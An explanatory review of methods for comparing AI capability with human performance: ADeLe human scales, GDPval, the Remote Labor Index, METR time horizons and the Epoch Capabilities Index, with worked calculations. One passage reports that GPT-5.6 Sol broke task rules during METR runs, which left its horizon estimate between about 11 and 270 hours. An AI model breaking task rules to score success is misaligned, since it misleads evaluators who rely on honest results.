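*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates how demanding each question is. Percentiles, by contrast, depend on who was in the sample, and point scores depend on which tasks the designers chose. ADeLe covers 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention, social cognition and several kinds of knowledge. A language model follows written rubrics to rate what each question demands on each dimension, from 0 to 5 or higher. On the spatial scale, for example, copying text without regard to layout is level 0, and predicting where a ball will land in a light wind is level 3. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same method, with GPT-4o as the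 rater, to choose smaller sets of test questions.

An AI system's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other dimension. The result is again a profile, but it doesn't change when new systems are added to the comparison. The levels aren't tied to human performance, so a reader can't tell from "level 4" how many people could do the same.

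Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to supply that link. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the factor by which the share shrinks with each level. The designers of ADeLe had assumed a base of 10. A question that 2% of people can answer would then be at level 1.7. With a base of 5, the same question would be at level 2.4.

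Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how many people would answer each one correctly. They took results from five sources, including PISA and TIMSS, which are international tests for school pupils, and ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests. They gave the models each question, the success rate of the group that took it and a description of that group. The models then had to estimate the success rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language, and for what people forget after leaving school.

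To check the method, the researchers had the language models estimate the success rate of everyone who took a test from the rate for one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and compared the estimates with the known rates. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 7 when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own rates. The models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the estimates worse overall on TIMSS. Estimating the success rate of the whole world requires much more extrapolation, and nobody can check the result.

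The estimates did not support the assumption of a single base. The estimated base was about 32 for volume (how much work a task takes), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. Taken literally, about 1 person in 680 would reach level 4 for knowledge and 1 in a million for volume. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so questions rated harder were hardly any harder for people, and a level on these two scales can't be converted into a rank among humans. For social cognition, questions rated harder appeared easier, probably because there were so few of them.

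Romero and colleagues conclude that, relative to people, current AI systems are stronger in knowledge than in the other dimensions. This fits the GPT-5 profile above, but the estimates are still too rough to support a precise claim such as "better than 99% of humanity at reasoning".

### Parity in paid work

Employers care more about finished work than about separate abilities. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The researchers selected the occupations by total wages and kept only those in which at least 60% of the job's tasks are digital. A task takes a professional seven hours on average and results in a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or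 a set of slides.

On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The work was not fully anonymous, because the models had recognisable styles and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The main measure is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, reached 47.6%.

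Because ties count in the AI's favour, a "win or tie" rate of 50% is slightly below parity. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40% and "win or tie" 60%. The grading is also noisy, since two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time.

Progress on GDPval has been fast. *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a TechCrunch story reprinted by Business Ghana, gives 13.7% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By December 2025 the best rate had risen to 70.9%, according to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a review that covers OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, in which models compete with one another for an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess. These later ratings compare models with each other and don't measure how often a model would beat a professional. In June 2026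 the company ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a rating of 1,890.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a far lower estimate of what AI can do. It uses 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis, and took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the freelancer.

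| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (at launch, October 2025) | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (at launch) | 2.1% |
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 16.1% |

UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives the launch figures, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the newer ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the 16.1% figure to July 2026. Better models account for only part of the rise, since the Center for AI Safety ran the newer models with a stronger harness, according to its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

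The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The automation rate also gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight. The average project cost $633 and the median $200. If the roughly 37 projects that Fable 5 completed had each cost $200, they would make up about 5% of the collection's total value.

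In the two original 2025 studies, the best AI did at least as well as professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons but on only one in 40 of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The type of work explains part of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval concentrates on activities common to many professions, such as writing and web research, at which AI is relatively good, while freelance work includes much more design, audio and video. Longer projects also give an AI more chances to fail. If a project consisted of ten independent pieces and an AI did each acceptably 70% of the time, it would get all ten right in only 2.8% of projects. The drop is smaller in real projects, because some mistakes don't matter and a careful worker can fix others, but the arithmetic shows how an AI can score high on short tasks and low on long ones.

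Neither benchmark covers a whole job. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and allow one attempt, and its creators found that models did worse with less context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both to go along with practical usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not show that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

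Two benchmarks also can't show how evenly AI is improving across the economy. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 job tasks. It finds mostly steady, broad improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. It includes only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it provides little evidence about the design and video projects on which AI does worst in the Remote Labor Index.

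### Whether people are the right reference point

One objection is that the human level is arbitrary. A taxonomy of human abilities gives an AI no credit for abilities that people lack, such as perception by laser scanner, an example from Burnell and colleagues. Crossing the human median need not mark any special change in a system, either. Romero and colleagues answer that useful units often have arbitrary origins. The metre began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and the horsepower let engineers compare very different machines. This supports using people as a unit, but a unit must also stay the same size, and the human scales are far from doing so because their bases vary from 1 to 32.

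In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that if developers concentrate on imitating people, machines become better substitutes for workers, who then lose economic and political bargaining power. Machines that extend what people can do leave workers with a claim to a share of the gains, and he expects them to create more value overall because they make new products and services possible. He thinks developers, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate. His objection is to what people build, and it doesn't rule out measuring how close AI is to human level. He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

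*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the tests themselves. Developers improve whatever benchmarks reward, and most benchmarks reward a system for beating people while working alone. They give no credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a user learn. The system that performs best alone may also work poorly with people. The paper cites research in which making an AI more accurate worsened the joint performance of people and the AI, because people found it hard to predict when the more complex system would be wrong. In another study, language models that commented on people's drafts helped non-experts produce work closer to that of experts, while models that wrote the drafts made experts' work worse.

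GDPval's figures show why parity is a poor threshold for usefulness. Suppose a professional needs seven hours for a task and one hour to check an AI's attempt, and does the work from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected time is 1 + 7(1 − p) hours, which is less than seven hours whenever p is above about 14%. At the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved, the professional would spend about 4.7 hours. Even at GPT-4o's 13.7%, the expected time would be just over seven hours. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse similar scenarios and also find potential savings. The calculation assumes that the professional can reliably tell good work from bad, which is in some doubt because graders agreed only 71% of the time.

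Testing people and AI together is expensive and noisy, though. The result depends on how skilled participants are at using AI, as Kulveit and colleagues admit. They propose keeping solo benchmarks for quick screening, using simulated users while a product is in development, and saving studies with real people for systems nearly ready for release. They accept that some systems, such as driverless cars, need thorough solo testing.

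The strongest reason to keep the human comparison is that many policy questions are about substitution. A government planning for unemployment needs to know which work an AI can finish without a person, and Mazeika and colleagues built their index to provide that evidence. Testing Brynjolfsson's warning about workers losing bargaining power to machines also requires knowing how well the machines can replace them. Team tests need the human comparison too. The first experiment that Kulveit and colleagues suggest would compare four ways of fixing real software problems: programmers alone, AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Without the first two conditions, which are an ordinary human baseline and an ordinary AI test, the researchers couldn't tell how much the partnership had added.

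## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index record how long professionals need for each task, but only to describe the tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses human working time to measure AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

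METR measures a task's length by timing people on it, and it averages only their successful attempts. The method therefore gives people no horizon of their own to compare with a model's, so a horizon of 110 minutes is neither above nor below human level. A model's horizon is informative mainly when compared with those of other models, which makes the measure a kind of benchmark trend. Measuring tasks in human time lets this trend cover an unusually wide range of models. Very weak and very strong models rarely get useful scores on the same ordinary benchmark. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds, with GPT-5, which managed tasks of about three hours, and calculates that GPT-5's tasks were 5,400 times "harder".

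### From human times to a curve

The method assumes that a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. It also reports that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

METR took its tasks from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and added 66 shorter ones. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest take a person seconds, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language. Another, which takes about eight hours, is to rewrite parts of a program for graphics chips so that it tests trading strategies faster. Each task has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

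METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how METR times people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality tests.

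Next, METR puts the model in a harness, adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs before the results count. The last step is to fit a curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The formula is

success probability = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

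where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

### Reading one model's curve

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to calculate the curve. The 50% horizon is 289/27, or about 10.7, times as long as the 80% horizon, which is 3.4 doublings. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so β × 3.4 equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and β is about 0.4. Each doubling of a task's length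 therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve falls slowly, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours still fails at almost three in ten one-hour tasks. High reliability also looks very distant, because extending the curve gives a 95% horizon of less than two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it.

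METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same pattern. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because this would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If the growth rates are the same, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 3.4 doublings after the 50% horizon, or about 14 months later if horizons double every four months. But Opus 4.5 did not fit this pattern, since its 50% horizon was a record while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

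The 50% chance is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again after a failure would therefore often not help. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

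### Why the doubling time depends on where you start

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, which would raise the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 8.

Lee's figures show where such differences come from. He gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows the doubling time in months between an earlier model and Opus 4.6, calculated from the estimate for Opus 4.6 and from both ends of its interval.

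| Starting model | Opus 4.6 at 5 hours | At 12 hours | At 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

METR fits a line through many models instead of joining two, but the starting date matters in the same way. If progress sped up around 2024, a line that starts in 2019 averages slow years with fast ones. A line that starts later describes recent progress better, but it covers fewer models, so an error in measuring the newest one affects it more. If the line starts with o1, the doubling time could be anywhere from about two to five months.

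The shape of the trend is also uncertain. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But the first half of an S-curve looks exponential, so we can't tell from the fit how long the growth will last.

METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In April, Lee had expected models to reach 40-hour tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every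 six or seven months. Models seem to have reached that length sooner, but the human times for the new set of tasks are mostly estimates. If experts overestimate how long the longest tasks take, the newest horizons are too long and the growth looks too fast.

Earlier revisions had smaller effects. When METR (2026) introduced its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR's revisions raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours, although the model hadn't changed.

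### Where the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14½ hours to 8 or 20.

The gentle slope makes this worse. With β at 0.4, a model whose success rate on long tasks is 5 percentage points higher has a horizon about 40% longer, and a handful of tasks can easily produce a 5-point error. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus points out that the tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% success. That would keep the existing tasks useful for longer, but it would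 not help estimate performance on projects of several weeks.

Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and a good average requires several attempts. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month. Estimated times are therefore hard to avoid, but they make the scale less convincing than the original.

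The scoring rule can matter more than the shortage of tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules of the task. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Adding tasks would not remove this uncertainty, and an ordinary confidence interval would not include it, because it comes from how success is defined.

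METR has been trying other measures alongside the time horizon. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it used five tasks, including one on conceptual arguments and one on training a small language model quickly within a budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which does have a point of parity with people, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves the same improvement as a person for less money.

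METR calculated the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become cheaper than AI, for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5%. The human cost is a rough estimate based on interviews with two contributors and a language model's judgement, so the horizons are rough too.

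### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues mainly that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. As evidence that the tasks are unrealistic, he cites the 2025 paper itself, which acknowledges that its tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and that few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

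His point about the sample affects the length of the horizons more than their growth. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors start without the background knowledge of someone who does the same work every day. If an employee who knows the code needs a quarter of a contractor's time, a four-hour horizon would be one hour when measured by that employee's time. If the same factor applied to every task, all the horizons would shrink by three quarters, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the bias varied with task length, for instance if familiarity saved a larger share of the time on long projects.

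The lack of realism is harder to correct for. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. In other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The acceleration since 2024 may be limited to fewer fields, because Epoch AI finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

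The November update tested work that computers can't check. In one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", while all models from a year earlier were clearly below it. This is progress, but METR had too few such tasks to measure how fast it is happening.

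### Horizons inside AI companies

Unlike METR, AI companies can observe how well agents do the work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents also succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. Work that an agent had apparently finished could still contain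 mistakes that took people a lot of effort to fix.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal horizons from OpenAI and Google with those that METR's trend would predict. METR had no reliable measurements for the newest models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, his estimates for the companies' models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

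Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmarks tend to use clear-cut tasks that a computer can score, while real work is messy. OpenAI partly agrees, and Faisal reports that the company found its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But the two measures also differ in ways other than messiness.

| | METR's original tasks | OpenAI's internal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set made for testing | Whatever researchers give to agents |
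| Human time | Mostly measured | Estimated |
| Success | Mostly scored by computer | Estimated from agents' work |

OpenAI's time estimates may also assume a researcher who already knows the company's code. If so, an hour of work at OpenAI corresponds to more than an hour on METR's scale, and part of the 33-fold gap comes from this difference in units. Growth is also hard to measure because the mix of tasks changes. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, repeats OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if employees moved on to harder work, and overstate it if they learnt which jobs suit an agent.

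Growth also looks slower at the 80% success rate Naam uses than at 50%. OpenAI's table has enough data to roughly fit METR's curve if we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's claim that internal horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast is therefore much better supported at 80% than at 50%. But the 80% horizon is also less certain, because its value of 16 minutes is extrapolated from a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes.

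The first of the three criticisms Naam responds to is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. This matters because his 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. If METR's figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, and Astra's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be just under four hours. That is 14 times OpenAI's adjusted 16 minutes, which is still a wide gap but far smaller than 133 times. The slope may have changed since Opus 4.5, so this is only a rough check on how much of the gap comes from the extrapolation.

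Another criticism is that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file or the instructions are wrong. Even a small share of these would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.4, its 80% horizon would be one-eleventh as long as on the possible tasks alone. OpenAI's success rates don't show how many tasks are impossible, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap this explains. These failures still matter to a manager who wants to know how much work she can hand over, because she loses time whatever the cause.

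The remaining criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence about its pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If this is right, slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon doesn't mean progress is slow everywhere.

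But METR's estimate measures speed on well-specified tasks, the kind on which Naam thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, so it can't be converted into a time horizon for everyday work at Anthropic. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

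## Benchmark trends and combined capability indices

METR compares models from different years by measuring the length of tasks in human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam used to estimate the horizons of the newest models, also puts old and new models on one scale, but it estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from benchmark scores alone. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single benchmark can track progress over a longer period. Even before a benchmark saturates, its scores are a poor guide to how fast models are improving.

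### Equal progress, unequal gains

Suppose a model has ability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, in the same units. A simple formula for the model's score is

score = σ(C − D),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that METR also uses. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each row of the table adds two units of ability.

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in score |
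|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points |

If models improved by a steady two units a year, their scores would rise slowly at first, then quickly for two years, and then level off. Near the top, small gains in score can represent a lot of progress. Going from 96% to 98% takes about nine times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 52%.

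Real scores show the same effect. *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, 142 points on the index. It scored 78% on a mock AIME exam but 19% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's main benchmark of very hard math problems with known answers. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath, less than half of GPT-5 mini's score. The same gap on the index would make almost no difference on a test that both models nearly ace.

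### How the index joins benchmarks

The index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which adds a slope α to the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do a few of them needs only a little more ability to do most of them. For a score to rise from 10% to 90%, ability must increase by 4.4/α units. The paper estimates that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the rise would take eight years on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and two years on one with a slope of 4.

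A low score could mean a weak model or a hard test. Scores from models that have taken several tests make it possible to separate the models' abilities from the tests' difficulties. Here is an invented example with two benchmarks.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 12% |
| Z | not tested | 50% |

If both slopes are 1 and the old benchmark's difficulty is 0, X has an ability of 0 and Y an ability of 2. Y scored only 12% on the new benchmark, so its difficulty must be two units above Y's ability, at 4. Z scored 50% on the new benchmark, so Z's ability is also 4. Z is therefore four units ahead of X, even though they never took the same test. Without Y's results, any difficulty for the new benchmark would fit the scores equally well.

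The real calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in all. A computer adjusted these numbers to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they would link too few benchmarks together.

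The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Nearly all models score close to zero on these, where the curve is flat, and the researchers think the method overstates the benchmarks' difficulty. The result also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions stayed the same.

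### What a point is worth

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore had to choose both. In the paper, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test about pronouns, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The paper puts these models 0.84 units apart, so one of its units equals about 24 index points.

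A score of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor whatever the model's starting score, so in this sense a rise from 140 to 150 is as large as one from 100 to 110.

We don't have to measure progress in odds, though. Suppose the best model scores 130 points one year, 140 the next and 150 the year after. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If the first model had a horizon of one hour, the others would have horizons of 4 and 16 hours, so the yearly gain would rise from 3 hours to 12. Progress would be steady on the index but accelerating in hours, so whether progress is speeding up depends on the scale as well as the models.

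One commenter on the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, argues that if AI progress is linear, the index is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show a straight line, because it draws on more varied data. Varied data makes the index less dependent on the quirks of one set of tasks, but it can't establish that equal steps in odds are equal steps in ability, because the logistic formula assumes this.

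The time horizon provides a check from outside the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models with published METR results, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. By the paper's formula, a year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

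### Whether progress sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks only at models that set a record on the index when they came out. It fits a line that may bend once, and the best fit puts the bend in April 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had found a bend in the same month. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, fits one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to earlier models.

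| Analysis | Earlier pace per year | Later pace per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.35 units | 0.69 units | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6.4 points | 14.2 points | 2.2 |

The three ratios agree, but they come from much the same scores, so they aren't independent confirmations. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the index's developers simulated progress without one. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio in the second row, and didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit as well as a bend.

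The earlier pace is especially uncertain because few models from before 2024 have many scores. GPT-4 has 126.2 points in the September data, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-4.5 came out two years later and has 137.6 points, which implies a pace of about 6 points a year. If GPT-4's true value were 122, which is inside its interval, the pace would be about 8 points a year and the acceleration would be smaller.

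Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of these appeared in September 2024, five months after the bend. The two-line version explains this gap. On 12 September 2024, its line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the line for other models, a jump equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. A single line that can bend but not jump must steepen earlier to fit the higher scores. In a wider comparison, Epoch AI found that separate lines for reasoning and other models also gave the best fit to METR's time horizons and an index of math benchmarks. This makes a change in 2024 more credible, at least in mathematics and programming.

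On this reading, progress sped up once and then continued at a steady pace. Record scores have stayed very close to the trend line for reasoning models, at least until late 2026.

| Model | Released | Index | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
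| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 168 |

The last figure comes from Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data. It is about six points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it, and roughly at the top of the range where Epoch AI would expect 90% of new record-holders to fall. One such result could be luck. Refitting could also explain part of it, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive. Globaia gives the original GPT-4 122 points, four fewer than in September, so refitting may have widened the gaps between models at the top of the scale as well.

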